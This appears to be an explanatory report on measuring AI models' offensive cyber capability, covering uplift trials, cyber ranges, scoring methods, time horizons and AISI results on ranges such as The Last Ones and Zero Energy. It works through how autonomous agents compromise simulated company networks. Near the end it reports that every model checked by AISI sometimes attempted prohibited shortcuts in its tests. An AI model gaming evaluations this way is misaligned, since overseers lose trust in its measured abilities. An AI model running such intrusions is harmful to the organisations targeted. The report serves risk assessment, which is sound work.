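An AI system can coach a beginner through an attack. Murphy and Stone expect that it may soon do all the work, leaving the person only to name the targets and goals. Far more people could then launch attacks, including those without technical training. Culprits could also become harder to identify, since investigators rely on attackers' habits, such as reused tools and, as in Night Dragon, working hours.

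An unskilled operator may not notice when the AI is wrong. This hardly matters for mass crime. Carlini and colleagues point out that if the model's mistakes cause 10% of attempts to fail, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. It matters more when the attacker has a single target and a mistake could alert the defenders. *SoK* stresses that attackers still need access to the target, operational judgement and a way to check results. For industrial equipment, they also need to understand the particular site.

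### Google DeepMind's framework

How much difference automation makes depends on which part of the intrusion it replaces. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for finding the parts that matter most. The Google DeepMind team distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers do more and work faster. The team is mainly concerned that AI could greatly reduce the effort needed for a stage that used to take months of expert work and so limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

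In this method, evaluators first collect typical attack chains. Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types, including phishing and attacks through previously unknown vulnerabilities, after studying more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Evaluators then identify the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or expertise. Next they test whether a model reduces what those stages require, for example by finishing sooner or by letting a less skilled person succeed. Finally, they combine the results to estimate how far the model reduces the time, money and expertise needed for the whole attack.

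To locate the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts studied thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 theft of personal records from the credit agency Equifax. They estimated what each kill chain phase would cost if a Google expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. On average, weaponization made up 36% of the cost, reconnaissance 19%, actions on objectives 18%, exploitation 10%, delivery 8%, command and control 6%, and installation 3%.

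Suppose a group has 1,000 days of expert labour a year and each intrusion takes 100 days, split among the phases in the proportions above. The table shows how many intrusions the group could carry out in a year if AI took over some of the phases completely, ignoring the cost of computing.

| Phases that AI takes over | Expert days left per intrusion | Intrusions per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
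| Installation | 97 | 10.3 |
| Weaponization | 64 | 16 |
| Weaponization and reconnaissance | 45 | 22 |
| All except actions on objectives | 18 | 56 |
| All except installation | 3 | 333 |
| All | 0 | No labour limit |

Automating installation alone makes almost no difference to the number of intrusions, while automating weaponization alone allows over 50% more. But the value of automating a phase depends on which other phases AI already handles. Once AI handles all the others, installation is the only human labour left, and automating it means that labour no longer limits the number of intrusions.

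The figures are rough because they come from thirteen unusually damaging attacks and the judgement of experts at one company. The costs of an ordinary ransomware attack may break down quite differently. Including just one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raises the share for actions on objectives from 11% to 18%. The estimates also assume a skilled worker, whereas a novice may be unable to complete even a phase that an expert finds easy. And a group can reuse one exploit on many victims but has to search each victim's network afresh, so automating weaponization saves it less than the table suggests, and automating the work inside the network saves it more.

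Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. They concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and do more, without giving them breakthrough abilities. The score is now out of date, but the method can be applied to any model.

### RAND's trial

Cost estimates can't establish whether people do better with AI. AISI commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to test this directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI and half were in control groups without it. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity.

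They attempted three end-to-end attack chains, with challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI groups used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Uplift, meaning how much better people did with AI than without it, was generally not statistically significant for completing a whole chain at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues take this to mean that AI helped novices get started, through basic skills or motivation, more than it helped them with the later steps.

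Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who finished. Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

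A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If half the participants were novices, there were about 39 in each group. Suppose 30% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain and 48% of those with AI did. The margin of error on that 18-point difference would be about 21 points, so the true effect could be zero or nearly 40 points. Even with all 157 people in one comparison, the margin would be about 15 points, far too wide to detect a 5-point gain. The results on the harder chains show more firmly that these models, used as chatbots, did not get most people to the end.

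That conclusion was soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had been given eight hours. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes froze. In one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

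The rerun used newer models and had them act through tools instead of advising a person, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes. Also, nobody was trying to detect or stop the agents.

### Helping a person and replacing one

The first RAND study measured uplift and the second measured autonomy, or how much an AI system can do on its own. One can be high while the other is low. A chatbot's user may fail at a step the model could complete, because the user doesn't know what to ask, misreads the answer or gives up. An agent built on the same model avoids those problems by running the commands and reading the results itself. A small uplift in a chatbot trial is therefore weak evidence that the same model would do badly as an agent.

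Conversely, a model that can't finish an intrusion may still save an expert weeks of work. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. Overall, the AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of the human teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.69, and the best human team beat the best AI-assisted one. The teams weren't randomly assigned, so those that used AI may have differed in other ways. Still, the smaller advantage among top teams agrees with RAND's estimates, in which novices gained more than technical participants.

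Uplift, where AI helps human attackers, lets each attacker do more and lets more people become attackers, but the number of intrusions still depends on how many people take part and how much of their time each intrusion takes. With full autonomy, the number would no longer depend on human labour.

### Is full autonomy the right thing to watch?

Much of the harm could come well before AI can run an entire intrusion on its own. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the American consultancy Booz Allen, reports that only one of the 18 models tested could carry out the full kill chain, but adds that "this is not the threshold for danger". Models that can run only parts of an intrusion already reduce the time and expertise attackers need.

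The example based on Google's estimates partly supports this. A group that still needed experts for actions on objectives could carry out more than five times as many intrusions as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an attacker who, according to an AI developer, automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. If labour were the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. For a hospital or a small company, that increase would matter more than whether a person still made the final decisions.

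Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, reached a similar view from nine attack scenarios. They divided the risk in each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage done. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time increased the expected harm, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. However, most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and human experts assessed only one scenario. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

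Autonomy is also worth watching. Withers expects the greatest change to come from automating the last and hardest steps, because until then the whole operation has to wait for people. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most lasting difference between higher-risk attackers and the rest was that the higher-risk attackers built harnesses that let a model link the stages of an attack with minimal human input. The study could include only attackers Anthropic had caught.

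Recent experience suggests that making one stage of an intrusion easier does not immediately produce a matching rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI has greatly increased the number of vulnerabilities that software makers find and fix, but that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation by early November. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless expects many more incidents within months. Attackers may be slow to adopt the new tools, defenders may be fixing the flaws in time, or the later stages of an intrusion may still need people who are in short supply.

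The kind of person an agent still needs may matter more than whether it needs one. In RAND's rerun, the agents were not fully autonomous because somebody had to restart frozen processes, but almost anyone could have done that. An agent that needs an expert for one difficult decision in each intrusion may look nearly as independent, but an attacker who wants to run a thousand intrusions would still have to find an expert.

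## How is the ability to run a whole intrusion measured?

Evaluators mostly use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks safely. They give an AI agent a starting position and a goal, let it work without help, and record how far it gets. The score depends on both the model's ability and the evaluators' choices, such as how much text the model may process and whether anyone defends the network.

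### Inside a range test

The designers first build a network for the agent to attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a layout with internet-facing servers in an outer zone, and workstations and application servers behind an internal firewall. In one exercise, the agent has to break into an outer machine, gain more rights and then take over the domain, the set of accounts and Windows machines that a company manages from central servers. Some test networks are as large as a small company's. *AEGIS* (2026) used one from a training exercise for human defenders, with 30 workstations, 11 servers and 5 network devices.

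The agent usually works from an attack machine with standard security tools installed, but evaluators differ in how much access they give it at the start. In the two ranges that AISI used until spring 2026, the agent had initial access to the network, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The multi-machine part of *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also begins from a foothold. In Zero Energy, AISI's later and harder range, agents could reach the network but had no password for it, as Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Simulated networks have no real employees to deceive, so these tests leave out the phishing emails and phone calls that begin many real intrusions.

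Evaluators must be able to check reliably whether the agent reached its goal. In Zero Energy, the goal was to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. In other ranges, the agent has to steal particular data or take over a particular machine. These goals are easy to score, but the agent doesn't have to decide what in the network is worth stealing, as a spy would.

Evaluators also limit how long the agent can work. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its spring 2026 range tests, and thought recent models would probably do better with more. RangeBench, a benchmark presented in *RangeFactory* (2026), allows one hour and 300 turns, where a turn is one cycle of the harness's loop.

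A model can solve a range on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators often repeat the test. In one exercise, AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs, or about nine runs per model on each range. RangeBench tests each model only once on each range under each set of conditions, but it has 1,148 ranges.

### How capture-the-flag tasks differ

AISI's suite of capture-the-flag puzzles has 95 tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI found that, with a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of the 95 tasks would cost about $9,500.

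Like a capture-the-flag suite, a range can contain flags, which are hidden pieces of text. One network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has 27 flags to mark the agent's progress. But an agent that misses a password in a range may never reach the machines behind it, while an agent that fails one puzzle in a capture-the-flag suite can still solve the next.

Ranges take much more work to build, which helps explain why there are so few. *AEGIS* noted in January 2026 that evaluations of AI hacking tools had mostly used single machines, narrow tasks or flat networks, where no internal barriers separate the machines. Its researchers found only one benchmark with several machines, and it was not yet public. SpecterOps, a security company that helped build AISI's ranges, now sells dozens of ready-made scenarios, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

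### Academic benchmarks

A test called a "cyber range" does not necessarily cover a whole intrusion. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of test, including ten exercises labelled cyber ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 60% of these, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model called alias1 each solved 50%, and another called alias0 solved 30%. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the alias models, so they were comparing their own company's products with competitors'. With ten exercises, GPT-5 solved only one more than alias1.

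Most of the ten exercises also look like attacks on single machines. The techniques listed for them include password guessing and privilege escalation, but not lateral movement. One exercise is mainly about decoding recorded network traffic. All four models did better on these exercises than on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, where GPT-5 solved 28%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 46%, alias1 31% and alias0 14%. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites CAIBench as evidence that success on isolated tasks does not reliably predict end-to-end success. These ten exercises are weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true.

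Other benchmarks do involve several machines. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two of them. Incalmo has ten environments of 25 to 50 machines each, based on earlier research and public reports of real attacks. PACEbench includes five tasks that require the agent to break into an outer system and use it to reach machines it can't contact directly.

RangeBench is far larger because its makers found a way to build ranges at scale. It has 287 attack chains, each placed in four network settings. The best model, Kimi-K3, reached the final goal in 55.7% of runs, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 41.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 36.2%. But Kimi-K3 did this well only when the researchers gave it a good deal of information about the task. It scored 20.1% with less information and 15.4% with the least, so a score from a range is hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluators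 told the agent. Success also fell by about ten percentage points when the same chain was part of a larger network.

### Ways to score a run

The simplest score is the completion rate, the share of runs in which the agent reaches the goal. It comes closest to measuring end-to-end intrusion, but it can't distinguish between two models that both always fail or both always succeed. The average number of steps reached also measures partial progress. Evaluators can also choose milestones, such as capturing an administrator's account, and report how many runs reach each one.

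These scores can rank the same two models differently. Suppose a range has 20 steps and each model gets ten runs. Model A completes the range four times and gets stuck after step 5 in the other six. Model B completes it once and gets stuck after step 15 in the other nine. Each run costs $80 with model A and $40 with model B.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 40% | 10% |
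| Average steps reached | 11 | 15.5 |
| Runs that pass step 10 | 40% | 100% |
| Cost per attempt | $80 | $40 |
| Expected cost per completed intrusion | $200 | $400 |

Model A is more dangerous when used by someone who wants to start an attack and leave it unattended, while model B may be more useful to a group with an expert who can do step 16. If the next version of model B could do that step itself, its completion rate might rise from 10% to nearly 100%. Evaluators therefore look at where runs stop as well as at the average.

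Steps are not a standard unit, so an attack with fewer steps can be harder to complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in only 3 of 10. Steps are also harder to count in a range without a planted path (a route to compromise that the designers put there on purpose), because designers who don't know how an agent could get through can't list the steps in advance.

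Models with the same completion rate can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The last row of the table divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, describes this measure in a review of ways to score agents. It assumes that an attacker can keep trying, with the same chance of success each time, which fits a criminal with many similar targets better than a spy who may get only one attempt.

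METR also distinguishes a model's score on a fixed budget from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. A fixed-budget score is fair if more money would barely change it. If the model is still improving when the budget runs out, the score measures only what it can do for that amount.

### Time horizons

Scores from one range can't show how fast models improve over several years, because early models fail the whole range and later ones may complete it every time. Researchers therefore use time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a set success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

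To find a model's horizon, researchers time experts on each task or estimate how long they would take. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit an S-shaped curve to its results. One common form of the curve is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where P(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

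The choice of success rate affects how fast progress appears to be. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. The 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. The higher rate matters more for an intrusion with many necessary steps. An agent that has to complete ten tasks in a row succeeds about 0.1% of the time if its chance on each is 50%, and about 11% of the time if its chance on each is 80%.

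AISI applies the method to its capture-the-flag tasks at an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. Its standard test allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimated that, within this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. This raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it could not yet tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

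### Why the token cap matters

The limit of 2.5 million tokens is low, and AISI keeps it partly so that models fail often enough for the method to work. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate drops to 80%. If a model solves nearly every task, the results never show that drop, and researchers can't tell whether the horizon is 20 hours or 200. AISI warned in May 2026 that success rates without the limit were so high that time horizons became impossible to calculate.

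This was already happening with the newest models despite the cap. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. With the cap in place, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

A few weeks later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported horizons at several token budgets. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Unless AISI had added longer tasks since May, the 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve as well as on observed failures.

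A low token cap affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token cap understates the progress between them. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

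### How fast horizons are growing

Other researchers have found rapid growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for a set of mainly software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with help from ten security professionals.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
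|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR | Mainly software | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR | Mainly software | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR | Mainly software | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |

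Using METR's results, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon for software has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to AISI's own figure for cyber tasks. Both organisations find that growth has sped up, but the rate depends on the starting date, the tasks and the success rate chosen. METR corrected an error in its measurements in March 2026, which may have changed its January figures slightly.

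The estimates are least certain for the strongest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When Metavert checked METR's public list on 6 October, it had no logged update after 8 May, so it did not cover the models released over the summer.

None of these horizons measures whole intrusions. AISI did not calculate horizons from its ranges because it had only two when it made its estimates. A model with a 14-hour horizon on self-contained puzzles may still fail an intrusion that would take a person 14 hours if the model can't choose a route or keep track of what it has gained.

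### What makes scores too high

Planted attack paths can make a range easier than a real network. The agent can assume that a way through exists, so it always makes sense to keep trying. The designers may also plant well-known kinds of vulnerability that a model has read about many times. *AgentCyberRange* criticises earlier tests for their fixed attack paths and small networks. Removing planted paths, as AISI did in Zero Energy, makes the test more realistic, but if every model fails, the evaluators may not know whether the task was hard or impossible.

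Most ranges also lack defenders. AISI describes the networks in its first two ranges as small and undefended. Zero Energy's machines ran software that could block some attacks automatically, but no security team or AI system responded to the intruder. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* adds AI agents that watch the network and can put defences in place during the attack. In those tests, only Claude Opus 4.6 could keep up a multi-step intrusion at every level of difficulty.

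In a test without defenders, an agent is not penalised for setting off alerts, so its score can overstate how well it would do in a monitored network. But the number of alerts is a poor measure of how stealthy the agent could be, because it had no reason to be careful. To measure stealth, evaluators would have to tell the agent to avoid detection and penalise it for being detected.

Mistakes in the set-up can help the agent too. Zorz reports that a router error in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. With such an error, the range no longer tests what its designers intended, although a real network may have similar errors.

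AISI switches off the developers' safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests) to measure what the model can do. This is a sensible way to judge the danger if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards, but it overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

### What makes scores too low

A weak harness can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI says the simple harness it uses for time horizons understates what models can do. METR ran the same tasks with two sets of testing software and found that two of five models scored significantly higher with one of them. In CAIBench's contests, where agents attacked opponents while defending their own systems, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that pairing a model with a suitable harness could improve results by up to 2.6 times. An attacker with a few months to improve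 a harness might therefore get much more from a model than an evaluator with a few weeks.

Some test failures have little to do with hacking ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found cases where the model refused to continue or its tools did not work properly. If evaluators count these runs as ordinary failures, they underestimate the model's ability.

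A range can also be harder to break into than the networks many attackers choose. Zero Energy had no outdated systems, no employees who might make mistakes, and stronger protections than many small organisations have. Agents in these tests work without human help, but a real attacker could step in when an agent gets stuck.

### Small samples and broken rules

With only ten runs per model, chance has a large effect on the score. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Even a model that succeeds in all ten attempts could have a true success rate of only about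 70%.

RangeBench's larger sample gives more precise results. If all 1,148 ranges were independent, the margin of error on Kimi-K3's 55.7% would be about 3 percentage points. Because each attack chain appears in four versions, the real margin may be closer to 6 points. But this precision applies only to the kinds of range that RangeBench contains. More runs can't correct for a lack of defenders or for a starting position that gives the attacker too much of an advantage.

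Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which an agent reaches the goal by breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in its cyber tests. The scoring of such runs can greatly change the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its mainly software tasks, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if rule-breaking runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's ability.

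## How far have AI models got in simulated networks?

By December 2026, two AI models had taken over a hardened simulated network in every run they completed. They had no human help, but nobody was defending the network. In April, the best model had finished a much easier network in only three of ten runs. These results come from three of AISI's cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a small company network, Cooling Tower includes an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

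| Range | Model | Published | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | None |
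| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

### The Last Ones

The attack on The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It averaged 22 steps across its ten runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached its limit of 100 million tokens.

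Older models gained much less from a larger token budget. The Decoder reports that in AISI's chart of steps completed against tokens used, GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while the curves for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply after the first million tokens.

Scores on capture-the-flag tasks had also risen quickly. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. That figure is a poor guide to performance on the range. An agent with a 73% chance at each of 32 steps, and only one try at each, would finish less than once in 20,000 runs, but Mythos Preview finished three times in ten. Most steps in The Last Ones must therefore be easier than an expert-level task, or the agent must often have recovered from failed tries, and probably both are true.

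AISI concluded from these runs that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Where the unfinished runs stopped

The results for The Last Ones allow a rough check of the simple model of a chain, in which every step has the same chance of success, *p*. If 30% of runs complete all 32 steps, then *p*³² = 0.3 and *p* is about 96.3%. If each run also ends at its first failure, the average number of steps completed should be

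*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² = *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*) ≈ 18.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, which leaves an average of nearly 18 for the seven unfinished runs. The simple model predicts only about 12 for those runs, so the failures seem to have come later than predicted.

One possible reason is that one step was much harder than the rest. If every run passed the first 18 steps, only three in ten passed the nineteenth, and those three completed all the remaining steps, the completion rate would again be 30% and the average about 22 steps. Opus 4.6's results also fit this explanation. If the chance of success were equal at every step, its average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and about two of its ten runs should have reached the end, but none did.

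The token limit could produce the same pattern even if no step is unusually hard. Agents in a range can retry after a failure, so a run often ends because the agent has run out of tokens, which tends to happen late in the chain. The 96.3% is therefore closer to the chance that the agent gets past a step before its tokens run out than to its chance of succeeding on one try.

Ten runs are also too few to rule out the simple model. Even if the model were exactly right, ten runs would average 22 steps or more about one time in six. A slightly higher success rate of 96.9% per step would give a completion rate of 37% and an average of 20 steps, both reasonably close to the observed figures.

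These explanations imply different things about future progress. If one hard step stops most runs, a model that learns to do that step could jump from 30% to nearly 100%. If the token limit is the main obstacle, an attacker could get further by spending more on tokens. The model has to improve at everything only if failures are spread evenly across the steps.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. This implies that the chance of failing each step fell from about 3.7% to 1.6%, a drop of about two percentage points that doubles the completion rate. With only ten runs for each version, chance could explain much of the difference. AISI nonetheless concluded that abilities can jump without a new model release, so a test result may be out of date even though the model's name hasn't changed.

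### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower tests whether a model can attack operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT section, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment.

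The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Help Net Security describes the attack as seven steps long, which implies a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 98.4% on The Last Ones. At 98.4% per step, the model would have completed Cooling Tower about 89% of the time. The steps in Cooling Tower must therefore be harder, or cover more work, than typical steps in The Last Ones.

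AI models later had more success with industrial systems, in tests that Booz Allen ran in an isolated industrial laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment. In one case, they went from a compromised machine at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

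This is a much better result than 3 out of 10, but the two tests can't be compared directly. Booz Allen used its own scenarios, and a network that takes 16 minutes to cross may have fewer obstacles than Cooling Tower. The laboratory tests still make it less likely that industrial equipment itself is what stops current models.

### The design of Zero Energy

AISI expected its first two ranges to become too easy. It said in April that tests on networks without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models, and it then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

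In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wanted to know whether a model could find and use an attack path in a company network where nobody had planted one. The network had also gone through a design security review and threat modelling, in which designers work out how an attacker might get in.

The company's network has three domains, one each for its corporate, management and research parts. Zorz describes them as separate Active Directory forests, Microsoft's term for domains (or groups of domains) with their own accounts and administrators. An attacker who takes over one forest doesn't automatically control the others. The agent's goal was to control the Windows machines in the research domain by recovering a scrambled form of the password for that domain's main administrator account.

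Several of Zero Energy's protections made it harder to steal passwords or use them elsewhere. Administrators with the highest rights worked from a dedicated machine, which should keep their passwords off ordinary computers. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, so an intruder could not easily read or alter messages between machines. Each machine also ran endpoint protection, software that tries to detect and block malicious programs. These protections made it much harder to move through the network as the Night Dragon intruders had moved through their victims' networks, by capturing one set of administrator passwords after another.

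The agents received only the goal, and Kimi-K3's results on RangeBench showed that a lack of further guidance can make a range considerably harder. The other two models' successes showed that a route existed, which would have been uncertain from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might still have found a way with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

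### The results on Zero Energy

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and Thesis9 reports that an unrelated computing infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. After the results came out, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

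Some news reports compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI had spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares breaking into a network with building one. It doesn't show how much faster the model was than a human attacker.

At about $60 an hour, an average American penetration tester would work for less than three hours for $168. In the earlier example of a 100-hour intrusion that succeeds one time in ten, each success had to bring in $60,000 to cover the labour. If an agent's attempt cost $168 and succeeded equally often, the figure would be $1,680. This leaves out the cost of getting into the network, collecting the money and avoiding arrest, and real networks might require longer runs. But even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the model would cost only $16,800 per success.

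A larger token budget does not explain the progress since April. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have fitted within the 100 million that AISI allowed in The Last Ones, if AISI counted tokens the same way.

AISI must also have run several of the attempts at once, as an attacker with several targets could. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, which is at most 96 hours. The median and fastest times imply that the twelve runs took more than 120 hours in total.

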